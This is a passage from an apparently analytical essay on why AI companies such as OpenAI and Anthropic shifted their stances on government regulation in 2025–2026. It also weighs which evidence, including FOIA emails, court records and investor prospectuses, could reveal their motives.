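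Anthropic kept asking for regulation, though a company that feared further punishment might have stopped. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's framework already included protection against unequal treatment and a right to challenge decisions in court. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026).

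Other companies seem to have been more cautious. A policy adviser who works with major labs told Politico that they were "walking on eggshells" in June 2026, after the government had restricted two companies' models. The remark supports the idea that companies sometimes kept quiet about rules they wanted, but it cannot show that OpenAI was afraid when it wrote its filing in March 2025.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

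Only three companies clearly changed their positions, which is too few to test seven explanations against one another. An analyst can account for almost any difference between OpenAI and Anthropic by pointing to their leaders, their customers or their politics.

The effects of events that happened close together are also hard to separate. Between 20 January and 6 February 2025, Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1 and the government requested comments on its AI Action Plan. The 2026 test has a similar problem, because the same advances in AI alarmed both the government and the companies. If OpenAI changed its position after Mythos appeared, it may have been responding to the technology, to the administration's reaction or to both.

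The motives overlap. Pleasing the administration can be good for business, and an executive can sincerely believe something that also benefits the company. Readers can rarely tell from public statements which motive mattered most.

Internal documents could help distinguish between these explanations. If a pre-election draft of OpenAI's March 2025 filing already proposed a purely voluntary partnership, goodwill towards Trump would be a much weaker explanation. It would be a much stronger one if staff removed a request for mandatory testing after the inauguration because they expected the White House to dislike it. Emails between the companies and the Commerce Department, which the public can request under the Freedom of Information Act, might show whether officials asked for changes.

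Lawsuits have already made some private records public. In Anthropic's San Francisco case, Defense Department records listed the company's hostile manner in the press as a reason for the designation. Platformer reported that lawyers in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI questioned Greg Brockman about a private journal in which he had written, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" The entry concerned OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company, not its lobbying. Similar notes about policy would be better evidence of motive than a blog post.

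Documents for investors could also be useful, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading them. Basu reports that Anthropic warned in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That suggests the company's warnings are not only for politicians, although lawyers often list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.
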